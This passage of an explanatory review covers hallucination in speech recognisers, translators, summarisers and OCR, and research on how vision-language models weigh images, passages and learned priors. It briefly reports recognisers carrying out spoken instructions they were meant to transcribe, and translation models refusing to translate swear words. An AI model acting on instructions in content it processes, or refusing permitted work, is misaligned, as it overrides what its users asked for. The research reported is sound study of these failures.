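| Projection, always on | 76.1% → 0.9% | 4.1% → 13.0% |
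| Projection, gated | 76.1% → 2.7% | 4.1% → 6.2% |

Where a speech detector is available, it may be the better choice. WhisperX, which uses one, had an average hallucination rate of 5.2%, only slightly above the gated projection's 4.1%, and its word error rate on the clear audiobooks was 2.7%. The gated projection rejected 2.9% of the real speech in the audiobook test. Audiobooks contain few isolated phrases like "thank you", so they are a poor test of whether any of these methods delete short pieces of real speech.

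Changes to the encoder and to the decoder both help, so these results don't locate the cause in one part of the model. In Zolkepli's experiments, models with only their attention layers trained still wrote words for 76% to 91% of the real recordings without speech, even with the spoken phrases included. Training the feed-forward layers as well, which process each position separately, helped in all 15 comparisons. Wang and colleagues got their large reduction by training attention heads alone, but they used different training data and a different test.

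### Recognisers built on large language models

Many newer recognisers replace Whisper's decoder with a large language model. *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a small connector network passes the speech encoder's output to the language model, much like the projector in a vision-language model.

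These systems also write text in response to noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a paper on recognising whispered speech, reports that Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each did this at a rate of 25.2%, and Funasr-ASR at 29.3%. The rate was 4.5% for a model trained to take account of how uncertain the signal is. The researchers used their own set of noises, so these rates don't show whether the systems are better or worse than Whisper.

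A general-purpose language model also brings new kinds of error. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unwanted translation and the omission of large parts of the speech. A recogniser may also carry out an instruction it was supposed to write down. For example, if a speaker in a meeting asks a colleague for a summary, the transcript could contain a summary instead of the request.

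Audio-language models, which answer questions about sound as well as transcribing it, can also invent speech. *MECAT* (2025) gives several models' outputs for two clips without speech. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B reported the words "I'm gonna be a daddy" in one and "you" in the other, while Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are too few to rank the models. *HalluAudio* (2026) also found that many audio-language models wrote fluent, specific transcripts of audio with no intelligible speech.

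### When written text contradicts the recording

Audio-language models often receive text along with a recording, and that text shapes their predictions of what was said. In *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, Billa (2026) gave models recordings with contradictory text in eight languages and told them to trust the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the text 16.6% of the time and GPT-4o 23.2%. When Billa replaced the audio with an accurate transcript, so that both sources were text, the rates fell to 1.6% and 0.9%. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

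Some of this gap could come from mishearing, since a model has to recognise speech before it can compare it with the text. But describing the text as deliberately corrupted cut the rate by 80%, which suggests that the models usually gave the text too much weight. The reduction doesn't prove that they then reported the audio correctly. Making them transcribe the recording first raised the rate by 14%.

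Models also neglect sounds other than words. In the benchmark from *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026), six audio-language models consistently relied on what a speaker said over how it sounded. In *DEAF* (2026), models often scored above 60% for sensitivity to changes in the sound but below 20% for following the sound when text contradicted it. *DEAF* interprets this as models detecting the evidence but not using it. Sensitivity alone is weak support for that, because a model can detect that a sound has changed without identifying what it is. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) provides more direct evidence, since it could still recover information about the audio from inside several open models even when their answers followed the text.

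## Do translation, summarisation and text reading fail in the same way?

Translation systems of the late 2010s worked much like Whisper, except that the encoder read a sentence instead of a recording. They too sometimes produced text unrelated to the input. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) called these outputs hallucinations and described a way to trigger them with small changes to the source sentence.

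### How one extra word can derail a translation

The researchers took German sentences that their system translated reasonably well and inserted a single token into each. They counted a hallucination if the new English translation shared almost no words with the old one. According to the online explainer *Hallucination*, they could cause a hallucination in 73% of the test sentences when the system always chose the most probable token. For a small Transformer, an early version of the design behind today's language models, the figure was about 15%. The risk from a random typo is much lower than these rates, because the researchers tried more than 300 tokens in several positions.

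Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the fragile sentences were ones the model had memorised. They trained ten models on different random parts of the same data and gave each sentence a score:

memorisation = average translation quality with the sentence in training − average quality without it

They then put each of 30 common words in front of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 others. At least one added word caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the others. This may be because a memorised translation depends on recognising the whole sentence, so an extra word can prevent the match.

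The gap depends on how the researchers measured quality. It shrank to 8 sentences against 4 when only an exact match with the reference translation counted. Many of the memorised sentences were odd, such as "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" for "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", which may make them easier to disrupt.

### Mismatched training pairs

In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 pairs of unrelated German and English sentences to 160,000 correct training pairs, then had each model translate the same 21 German sentences.

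| Mismatched pairs in training | Result on 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| Different German sentences, each with a different English one | 7 hallucinations |
| Different German sentences, all sharing 21 English ones | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data |
| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 different English ones | 16 repetitive loops |

With the shared English sentences, one model translated a German sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation, which it had never seen in training, as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this." The same pattern produced only two hallucinations from English to German. The test was small, at 21 sentences, but the kind of mismatch clearly affected the kind of error.

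The shared sentences resemble the likely origin of Whisper's "thank you for watching", where many different sounds had the same caption. The models still scored within half a point of the undamaged model on a standard test set, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem.

Models can pass these errors on, because developers often train a new translation model on the output of an older one. When Raunak and colleagues retranslated the original training data using the model with the shared English sentences, the number of suspected hallucinations rose from 41 to 688. It rose to 120 even with the undamaged model.

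### Continuing from a wrong start

During training, a translation model predicts each word from the source and the correct preceding words. In use, it predicts from the source and the words it has already generated, which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained without seeing its own mistakes may learn to rely too heavily on the preceding words.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on other subjects. The model translated a sentence from the Koran, "So höre nicht auf die Ableugner" ("So do not listen to those who deny the truth"), as "Do not drive or use machines."

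The German word "nicht" means "not", so "Do not" is a reasonable start to the translation. But in medical leaflets, those words often introduce a warning about driving. Once the model has written "Do not drive", the text so far makes "or use machines" very likely, and the source has little influence on the rest.

Hallucinations made up 33% to 35% of translations on unfamiliar subjects, but only 1% to 2% of translations of medical texts. Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences. On unfamiliar subjects, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable.

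One experiment tested the role of exposure bias by training the model further on its own translations, making the better ones more probable. This cut hallucinations from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another. Exposure bias therefore explains some of the failures, but most remained. The encoder's poor representation of unfamiliar text is a likely cause of many of the others. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) studies exposure bias by measuring how much the source contributes to each word, a method covered in a later section.

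The share of hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% when the system searched more widely for a probable translation, tracking 50 candidates at each step instead of one. A wide search can keep an unrelated sentence despite its improbable start, then select it because its later words are so predictable.

### How often do current translators invent text?

For major languages, complete breakdowns are now rare. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg translated about half a million English news sentences into five languages for *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025). An automatic detector flagged as hallucinated 1.74% of translations by NLLB-3.3B, an older encoder–decoder system, and 0.127% of those by ALMA-7B-R, a system based on a large language model. Further training on pairs of hallucinated and sound translations cut ALMA's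 rate to 0.005%.

ALMA's hallucination rate was 0.01% for German and 0.46% for Chinese. With a looser detection threshold, its overall rate was 1.07%, so the lower figures cover only severe failures. Most of its hallucinations were loops of repeated text, and quotation marks, web addresses or words in capitals made hallucinations more likely in some languages.

The situation is much worse for languages with little training data. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested Google, Microsoft and several language models on health texts in 36 languages. Translations from English into languages such as Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, sometimes scored below 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. A common guide describes anything below 10 as "almost useless". Bansal and colleagues take such scores as a sign that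 the language models were hallucinating, although a poor but real attempt at translation could also score this low. GPT-5.4-mini produced text in all 36 languages, so the fact that a model returns a translation is no evidence that the translation is usable.

Question answering shows a similar gap between languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found more unsupported text in Danish and especially Icelandic answers than in English and German ones, though its detector may raise false alarms more often in the smaller languages.

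Large language models also make small, plausible additions that are hard to spot. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) gives the example of an English sentence about the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". In the Dutch translation, the model replaced "its" with "North Korea's". The model may have guessed the country correctly, but the English sentence doesn't name one.

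Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, found that their quality-checking software sometimes rated such translations as good. They also point out that some additions are welcome. Human translators spell out acronyms that readers may not know, so removing every extra word would make some translations worse.

Standard tests may miss many of these failures. Slator's *Alibaba Flags Hallucination Risks in Multilingual AI Translation* reports that many models have hallucination rates near zero on existing benchmarks, which Alibaba's researchers consider too easy.

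### Answering from memory instead of the passage

Summarisers can add facts from training in the same way. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found unsupported content in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries generated by systems of the time. Most of the human-written summaries in the training data also contained unsupported content, so the systems were partly imitating those examples.

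Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) measured reliance on memory directly in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by replacing the answer in a passage with another name. A passage about the Eiffel Tower might then place it in Rome, and a model that still answers "Paris" is using its memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares the results with those of later studies. In the 2021 study, models answered from memory 47% of the time. In a 2024 study with fluent passages written to support the false answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. In a study that supplied 50 to 100 passages, models answered from memory in less than 3.6% of cases.

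*Three Regimes* attributes these differences to the quality and amount of evidence. This is plausible, although the studies also used different models, which could explain some of the differences. When only one name in a passage is changed, the rest of the passage may contradict it, which is a good reason to doubt the new name. Newer tests such as *MemoReason* (2026) therefore keep details like gender and nationality consistent wherever a replaced name appears.

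A model may also follow a passage because it never knew the answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) asked models the same questions without a conflicting passage, and small models could rarely name the author of a book or the founder of a company. High rates of following the passage in such models are little evidence of how they handle a strong prior.

Models are particularly likely to rely on what they learned in training instead of a supplied passage when the fact is one that changes over time. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that how changeable a fact is predicts this better than how well known it is. These are the facts for which people most need a model to use an up-to-date document.

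The opposite failure, in which the input overrides learned knowledge, also persists. *Three Regimes* cites a study in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions meant to test its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible text that contradicted the right answer.

### The same passage as a picture

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested whether models treat a passage differently when it is given as an image instead of text. They first established the prior answers of 13 models, then gave each model a passage that contradicted its answer. A model counted as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer all three times. The table converts some of their results into ratios, where 2.0 means the model followed the image twice as often as the text. ConflictQA uses fluent passages written by a language model, and NQ-SWAP uses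 Longpre and colleagues' method of replacing names.

| Model | ConflictQA | NQ-SWAP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 7B | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A ratio of 2.5 means that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the text version of the ConflictQA passages at most 40% of the time, because it can't have followed the image version more than 100% of the time. That is far below the 96% in the earlier study, but it isn't necessarily a fault, since rejecting a passage is reasonable when it contradicts a correct answer the model has learned. Rejecting an image of the same passage is equally reasonable, though, so the model must be miscalibrated on at least one of the two formats.

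The way a model processes images accounts for part of the effect. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its ratio on NQ-SWAP fell from 1.2 to about 0.5. LLaVA's method may make small print too hard for the model to read, in which case it would rely on memory instead.

Lee and colleagues also gave models a text and an image that contradicted both each other and the models' memory. On ConflictQA, seven of the 13 models favoured whichever came second. Order is a poor guide to reliability, so at least in these models the preference reflects prompt layout more than the quality of the evidence.

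### Familiar phrases and improbable answers

Models can fail even at copying when the text is familiar. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One prompt contains an instruction to write a quote ending in "heavy", followed by the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to write the usual ending, "fonder", probably because they had memorised the saying better. In another task, models had to repeat sentences exactly, including deliberate mistakes, and larger models corrected the mistakes more often.

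The effect also occurs without a famous phrase. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 decode messages in which each letter had been shifted along the alphabet. It got 51% right when the decoded message was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. The rule was the same in both cases, so the prior apparently helped when it favoured the right answer and hurt when it didn't.

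The same researchers tested o1, an early reasoning model, in 2024. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but it still did better on probable messages than on improbable ones, and it used more reasoning on the improbable ones. Working through the letters one by one seems to reduce the prior's influence without removing it.

### Document readers that correct the page

Software that reads text from images can also correct text it is supposed to copy. DeepSeek-OCR encodes a page as a small number of image tokens, which a language model then turns back into text. Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, tested how much it relies on what it has learned about English. They altered the words on 112 pages and measured the precision of the output in three modes, of which Tiny uses the fewest image tokens and Base the most.

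| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Key words replaced with absurd ones | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| Random letters | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The errors tended towards real words. DeepSeek-OCR read "ayreadl" as "already" and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected". In a sentence with absurd replacements, it turned "Squeaker" into "Square" and "rebound" into "rebroadcast". An OCR model that makes such errors could silently change a name or a code in a contract or lab report.

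Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination". In Tiny mode, 88% of the output on ordinary pages was correct, and using context to settle an unclear letter is good practice when the page is in ordinary English. Random mixed-case strings are also harder to read for other reasons, and they are unlike anything the decoder normally produces.

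The absurd words are a fairer test because they are still made of English-like parts. They lowered Tiny's precision by 11 points but Base's by less than one, so the model mostly reported what was on the page when it had enough tokens to read it. Base had more trouble with misspellings than with absurd words. If the precision figures count whole words and the other words were unaffected, Base copied only a little over half of the misspelled words correctly. Tiny's drop is too large to come from the misspelled words alone, so they must also have made the words around them harder to read.

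Other text-reading systems that generate their output with a language model had the same weakness. Qwen2.5-VL 72B fell from 98.7% on ordinary text to 56.8% on random letters. PaddleOCR-v5, a much smaller system that keeps visual recognition separate from language, fell only from 94.4% to 89.5%. Like the frame-by-frame speech recognisers, it loses less accuracy on unusual input but is somewhat less accurate on ordinary material. A separate recognition stage doesn't guarantee good results. MinerU, another system of this type, scored below 10% even on ordinary text because it treated the whole page as a single box.

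### Same mechanism or only the same appearance?

One way to tell these failures apart is by whether clearer input fixes them. It fixes many of DeepSeek-OCR's errors, just as more image tokens corrected the leg count for the five-legged wolf. The medical translator's warning about machines is more like Whisper's "thank you for watching", since both are stock sentences from the training data.

The loops in translation and document reading probably have the same cause as Whisper's. When Liang and colleagues put too much text on one page, DeepSeek-OCR first repeated phrases and then wrote "The following text is a placeholder for an image."

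A model that rejects a typed passage can already read every word, so clearer input would not help. It has to decide whether the passage or its memory is more reliable, and sometimes memory is. It falls back on its prior, as a model does when it says that a five-legged dog in a picture has four legs, but here the question is whether the source is credible, not what it contains. In the cipher errors, the model receives every letter but makes mistakes in decoding and ends up with a more probable message, much as a model that counts poorly falls back on four legs.

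Some failed translations have little to do with priors about the content. Vasileva and Sim found models that refused to translate swear words or added comments such as "no translation needed". *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (2025) separates failures to follow the instruction from failures to follow the source. A refusal is a failure to follow the instruction, and giving the source more weight would not prevent it.

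## How does a model settle a conflict between evidence and prior?

When a picture and a passage disagree, a model could follow the source it is more confident about and ignore the other, or it could add up the evidence from both. Barua and colleagues found that adding up the evidence describes models' behaviour much better. They could largely predict how a model would resolve a conflict from its answers to each source alone, using two fitted weights.

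### Adding up text, image and prior

Each of their 2,765 test items combines a question and an image with a passage that supports a different answer. For example, the image shows a clear blue sky and the passage describes an overcast gray one. Neither answer counts as correct, because the aim is to find out which source the model follows. The model's preference between the two answers is a log-odds:

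preference = log [p(gray) / p(blue)]

The researchers measured this preference four times for each item: with both sources, with only the passage, with only the image, and with only the question. The last measurement is the prior. By Bayes' rule, the evidence from a source is the amount by which it shifts the preference away from the prior:

text evidence = preference with passage − prior

image evidence = preference with image − prior

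If the passage and the image are independent evidence about the answer, their contributions add, as in the earlier calculation for the dog's legs. A model may also count a source for more or less than it is worth, so the full rule gives each one a weight:

preference with both = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

Suppose the question alone makes "gray" twice as likely as "blue". Adding only the passage makes "gray" 40 times as likely as "blue", and adding only the image makes "blue" ten times as likely as "gray". Each source shifts the odds by a factor of 20, in opposite directions. If both sources have a weight of one, the shifts cancel, leaving the prior odds of 2 to 1 for "gray". If the image's weight is raised to 1.5, the odds become about 2.2 to 1 for "blue".

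To test the rule, Barua and colleagues blurred the images and randomly replaced words in the passages, in increasing amounts. They fitted the weights using only cases where at most one source was damaged, then predicted the preferences on new items where both were damaged. The table compares their rule with three others by R², the share of the variation in preferences that a rule predicts.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
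|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both, with weights of one | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add both, with fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

Adding an interaction, which lets the strength of one source change how much the other counts, made almost no difference. The weights also carried over when the researchers damaged the inputs in new ways, by blacking out parts of the image and making the passage less relevant. The old weights gave an R² within 0.021 of the R² from newly fitted weights.

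The evidence for the prior's role is weaker because the researchers didn't vary the prior separately. In three models, the prior had about as much weight as Bayes' rule requires, but in Qwen3.5-4B it had only 53% to 66% of that weight.

The rule also can't be used to determine why image evidence is weak. The measure of that evidence comes from the model's own answers, so it falls whether the encoder loses a detail or the decoder fails to use it.

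### Following the text while giving images more weight

Some earlier studies reported that vision-language models have a "blind faith in text", while others found a preference for images. The rule can account for both. On undamaged items, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence, because the passage states its answer outright, while the model has to work out the image's answer. A model can therefore follow the text even if it gives images more weight, as Qwen3.5-4B did.

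| Images | Strength of text evidence relative to image | Weight of text relative to image | Contribution of text relative to image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1.44 | 0.661 | 0.95 |
| Everyday photographs | 2.03 | 0.563 | 1.14 |
| Real-world scenes | 2.88 | 0.675 | 1.94 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The strength of the evidence explains why the model followed the text more on some sets than on others. The weights explain little of this difference, since they favoured the image on all three sets. So how often a model follows the text is a poor measure of whether it gives text too much weight.

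Barua and colleagues took this approach from research on human perception. Ernst and Banks found in 2002 that people combine sight and touch nearly optimally, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. When people see an object poorly, for example, they can rely more on touch than on sight. Psychologists once explained conflicts between the senses by saying that one sense dominates, as when a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the puppet.

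People also deviate from the ideal, for example through a general bias towards vision, and researchers described those deviations with extra weights much like the ones above. The comparison covers only the rule that fits the behaviour, so it doesn't imply that models and brains work alike inside, or that models weigh evidence optimally. If models did weigh evidence optimally, setting every weight to one would have matched their behaviour as well as the fitted weights did.

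### Image clarity and the strength of the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell tested the case that Barua and colleagues left open, in which a picture contradicts what the model learned in training. Their main results come from WHOOPS, a collection of pictures that defy common sense, such as the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. An item counted only if the model preferred the prior answer without the picture, which left 391 to 425 items per model. They then fitted this formula:

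log-odds that the image wins = a × clarity − b × prior strength + constant

Prior strength is how strongly the model prefers the prior answer when it has no picture. Clarity depends only on how much blur or noise the researchers added.

Both weights were reliably positive in ten of the eleven models. In the eleventh, Gemma-3-12B, only the prior's weight was uncertain. In most of the fits, the effect of clarity didn't depend noticeably on the strength of the prior. In three LLaVA models, the researchers also strengthened or weakened the prior by adding words before the statement, and the decisions shifted as expected. This is good evidence that prior strength affects the answer rather than just correlating with it.

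Together, though, clarity and prior strength explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between decisions. Barua and colleagues' R² of 0.69 to 0.86 is much higher, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Barua and colleagues measured the image evidence separately for each item. Vankadaru and DuTell gave every picture with the same amount of blur the same clarity score, even if the eagle was in plain view in one and half hidden in another. Barua and colleagues also predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer on each item, while Vankadaru and DuTell predicted only which answer it chose.

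Image clarity also affected the outcome in three leading models of 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. With clean images, each model followed its prior over the evidence in only two to four of roughly 40 to 60 pictures. Override is now uncommon in the best models when the picture is clear and a whole object contradicts expectation.

### The object that contradicts the prior

Most of the image's influence comes from the object that contradicts the prior. In ten of the eleven models, blurring only that object (such as the eagle) lowered the preference for the image answer by 0.59 to 1.91 in log-odds. Removing the object's colour also had more effect than removing colour from the rest of the picture. Removing colour from an equally large area elsewhere changed the preference by at most 0.13.

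When Vankadaru and DuTell heavily blurred a whole picture and then restored only the object, the share of answers that matched the image rose by 10 to 35 percentage points. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed that share by −2 to +6 points.

Sharpening the object or raising its contrast in a clean picture didn't help in any of the nine models they tested, though they had predicted it would. Enlarging the object didn't help in the three LLaVA models either. Apparently, the models already get what they can from the object when the picture is clear.

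In eight of nine models, cropping the picture to the object lowered the share of answers that matched the image, by up to 13.4 points. Vo and colleagues found that cropping animals to their legs helped, but their models started with much lower accuracy, which could explain the difference. Suppose a crop corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 13% of its right ones, both within the range that Vankadaru and DuTell measured. A model that starts with 75% of its answers right loses about 5 points, while one that starts at 17%, like the models on Vo and colleagues' altered pictures, gains about 14.

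### Where the evidence reaches the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell traced the evidence through the network with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on a picture and on a grayscale copy, which contains less evidence, then inserted activations from the grayscale run into the normal run, a few layers at a time. If this lowered the model's preference for the image answer as much as the grayscale picture itself did, the replaced activations had carried the missing evidence.

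In the early layers, all of the effect came from the positions that hold the image tokens. In the late layers, most of it came from the answer position, where the model computes its next word. The two contributions were equal at a point between 53% and 74% of the way through the network, depending on the model. A crossover has to happen somewhere because the image enters at one position and the answer comes out at another, so the finding is its depth. Even within a model, the crossover came up to 19 percentage points later when the second run used a different picture of the same scene.

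The crossing occurred at nearly the same depth when the picture agreed with the prior, so override doesn't seem to need a special mechanism that switches on in a conflict. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found a similar pattern with another method. Information useful for outlining objects built up over the first two thirds of the language model, then dropped steeply.

Vankadaru and DuTell looked for the attention heads that write the image's evidence into the answer. They picked the 20 heads with the largest contribution on half of the items and tested them on the other half. Replacing the heads' output with its average turned 4% to 25% of image answers into prior answers in seven of the eight model types, compared with at most 6.5% for random heads from the same layers. The exception was Gemma-3, at 1.8%. Most image answers remained image answers, so these heads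 contribute but are not the only route for the image's evidence.

Amplifying the same heads threefold recovered 12% to 33% of the answers in which the prior had overridden the evidence. The method didn't transfer well to the ViLP pictures, where the chosen heads did better than random ones in only five of nine models, and the amplification spoiled 3% to 12% of the answers that had followed the image.

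*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found a similar imbalance. Patching turned 60% to 84% of image answers into prior answers, but the paper's methods for strengthening the image improved results by at most 3.8%. One explanation is that amplification can only scale up what the network has already computed. If the evidence for the eagle is weak or mixed with other signals, amplifying it also amplifies those signals.

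Lietzow and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, that models follow the picture by default and need certain heads to answer from the prior. They identified a set of these heads, 2.5% to 4.8% of the total, and disabled them. This changed 68% to 96% of the answers to questions like "What color is a strawberry usually?", but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers to questions about the colour in the picture.

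The two results are compatible because the heads were chosen differently. Vankadaru and DuTell chose heads that support the image's answer, while Lietzow and colleagues chose heads that matter for the difference between the two questions. The heads in this second set may partly act on the word "usually", as Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge. When they instead chose heads by changing the picture rather than the question, disabling those heads changed up to 40.6% of the answers about the picture.

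The main analysis also used only items where the model had answered both questions correctly. This excludes every case in which the prior wrongly overrode the picture, so "vision by default" doesn't cover errors such as counting four legs on a five-legged dog.

### Failed predictions and ordinary photographs

Vankadaru and DuTell wrote down 19 tests and their criteria before running them, except for one test they added after seeing some of the results. Two succeeded on every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results and three could not be completed. The failures include the prediction about sharpening the object, the use of the 20 heads as a general correction, and the prediction that word counts from two public text collections would track the strength of models' colour priors. Those correlations were only 0.07 to 0.18, although counts from the models' own training texts might have matched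 better.

Several findings did not carry over to NaturalBench, a set of yes/no questions that are each paired with two ordinary photographs with opposite answers. The answer a model gives without seeing a photograph is therefore right for one and wrong for the other. The three LLaVA models tested were 22 to 37 points less accurate on the photographs that contradicted that answer.

Removing the colour from the relevant object now mattered only about as much as removing it from everything else. That is still a large effect for an object that covers about a tenth of the picture, but on WHOOPS the object's colour had clearly mattered more than the rest. An attempt to push the models away from their text-only answers raised accuracy by 2.9 to 13.6 points where the photograph contradicted those answers, but lowered it by almost as much where the photograph agreed with them. Overall accuracy fell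 slightly.

The likely reason is that the prior on these questions is mostly a tendency to say yes or no, with little knowledge about the object. Pictures built to defy common sense set a specific expectation against a specific object, which few real photographs do. One result that did carry over is that the eventual decision was usually visible before the final layer. After a correction for the yes/no tendency, the preference in the middle layers ranked image answers above prior answers 88% to 98% of the time.

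### Redrawing pictures from the last layer

If the picture's evidence reaches the decoder but the prior still determines the output, the evidence should be recoverable from inside the model. The redrawn animals that Li and colleagues produced, described earlier, are among the clearest demonstrations of this. The image generator received only 256 vectors per picture, without the question or the original image, so it was unlikely to add a fifth leg unless the vectors encoded one.

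The result also held beyond legs. Annotators could read altered colours, sizes or weights from 92% to 98% of the redrawn pictures, but fine texture mostly disappeared.

Nothing after the last layer could have added the information about the legs, so it must also have been present at the image positions in earlier layers. But the model answers from a different position, and Vankadaru and DuTell found that this answer position has taken in most of the image evidence well before the last layer. The redrawn legs therefore show that the information survived, but not that it was in a form the answer position could use in those earlier layers.

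### Using or ignoring the picture on request

Li and colleagues also tested whether models can follow an instruction to rely on either the picture or the prior. Their benchmark, WhatIfVis, has 3,049 altered pictures that test colour, number, size, weight, and settings such as what surrounds the Eiffel Tower. Each question comes with two instructions in turn, one to consider only the image and one to ignore it. A model passes an item only if it prefers the image answer under the first instruction and the prior answer under the second.

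Six open models passed 14.7% of the items on average. Guessing would pass 25%, and a model that ignored the instruction would pass none. The models therefore often preferred the same answer under both instructions.

The researchers then looked for a single direction in the activations that controls the choice. They replaced the part of the activation vector *h* that lies along a learned direction *u*, a vector of length one, with a fixed amount *c*:

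h′ = h − (h·u)u + cu

One value of *c* steers the model towards the picture and another towards the prior, so the prompt doesn't need an instruction to follow either one. The table gives averages over the six models. In the last row, a sentence rather than a picture stated the altered fact.

| Condition | Image or sentence answer when wanted | Prior answer when wanted | Both on the same item |
|---|---|---|---|
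| Original models, with instructions | 45.7% | 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Learned direction, no instructions | 54.7% | 77.6% | 37.7% |
| Further training, with instructions | 62.5% | 88.4% | 52.7% |
| Sentence instead of picture, original models | 73.9% | 69.5% | 43.4% |

Replacing the learned direction with a random one gave only 5.9%, so the improvement depends on this particular direction. The researchers learned the direction only from the questions about settings, but the improvement also held for other kinds of items. The method makes a model easier to control, but it doesn't determine when the model should rely more on the picture, so somebody still has to choose the value of *c*. Even when steered towards the picture, the models preferred the image answer only slightly more than half the time.

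The last row shows that the models could ignore a picture about as well as a sentence, but were much worse at following a picture. Li and colleagues treat the sentence as an upper limit because it states the answer outright, much as the passages in Barua and colleagues' tests do. The gap was largest for counting, where a sentence gives the number but a picture requires the model to count. The original models passed 2.8% of counting items with pictures and 60.4% with sentences.

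### Seen but not used, or lost in the encoder?

Several studies conclude that models mostly fail to use the visual information they encode. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested models on six tasks that depend on vision, such as finding which of four points matches a reference point. The models often scored no better than chance, although the output of their image encoders contained the information the tasks required. Fu and colleagues could read out this information about as accurately at every layer of the language model, so it wasn't lost there either. They place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret the image vectors.

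*VLMs Need Words* (2026) suggests that models leave usable visual information unused because they turn what they see into words and then reason about the words. Models did much better with things that have names than with things that don't, even when their internal representations were good enough for both. Teaching them made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. On this account, a model shown a five-legged wolf labels it "wolf" and then reasons from that word, which it associates with four legs.

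Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such failures are. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 images. For each wrong answer, they used a small classifier to check whether the image vectors contained evidence of the object and of the right property. The classifier detected both in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

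A classifier can report evidence that isn't there, so they also calculated a lower limit:

share of unused evidence ≥ 1 − (errors with no evidence found) / (errors with no evidence found after degrading the object)

Suppose the classifier finds that evidence is missing in 15% of errors, and in 60% once the object is blurred or partly covered. If it detects missing evidence at least that reliably in the original pictures, then at most 15/60, or 25%, of the errors lack evidence, so at least 75% have it. The actual lower limits were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

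Interventions support the same conclusion. When Veikherman and colleagues increased the models' attention to the object, the share of errors corrected was twice as high where the classifier had found evidence as where it had not. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, also raised accuracy by highlighting regions that the model's own deeper layers attended to. These results are stronger evidence than a classifier's success because neither intervention gives the model new information about the picture.

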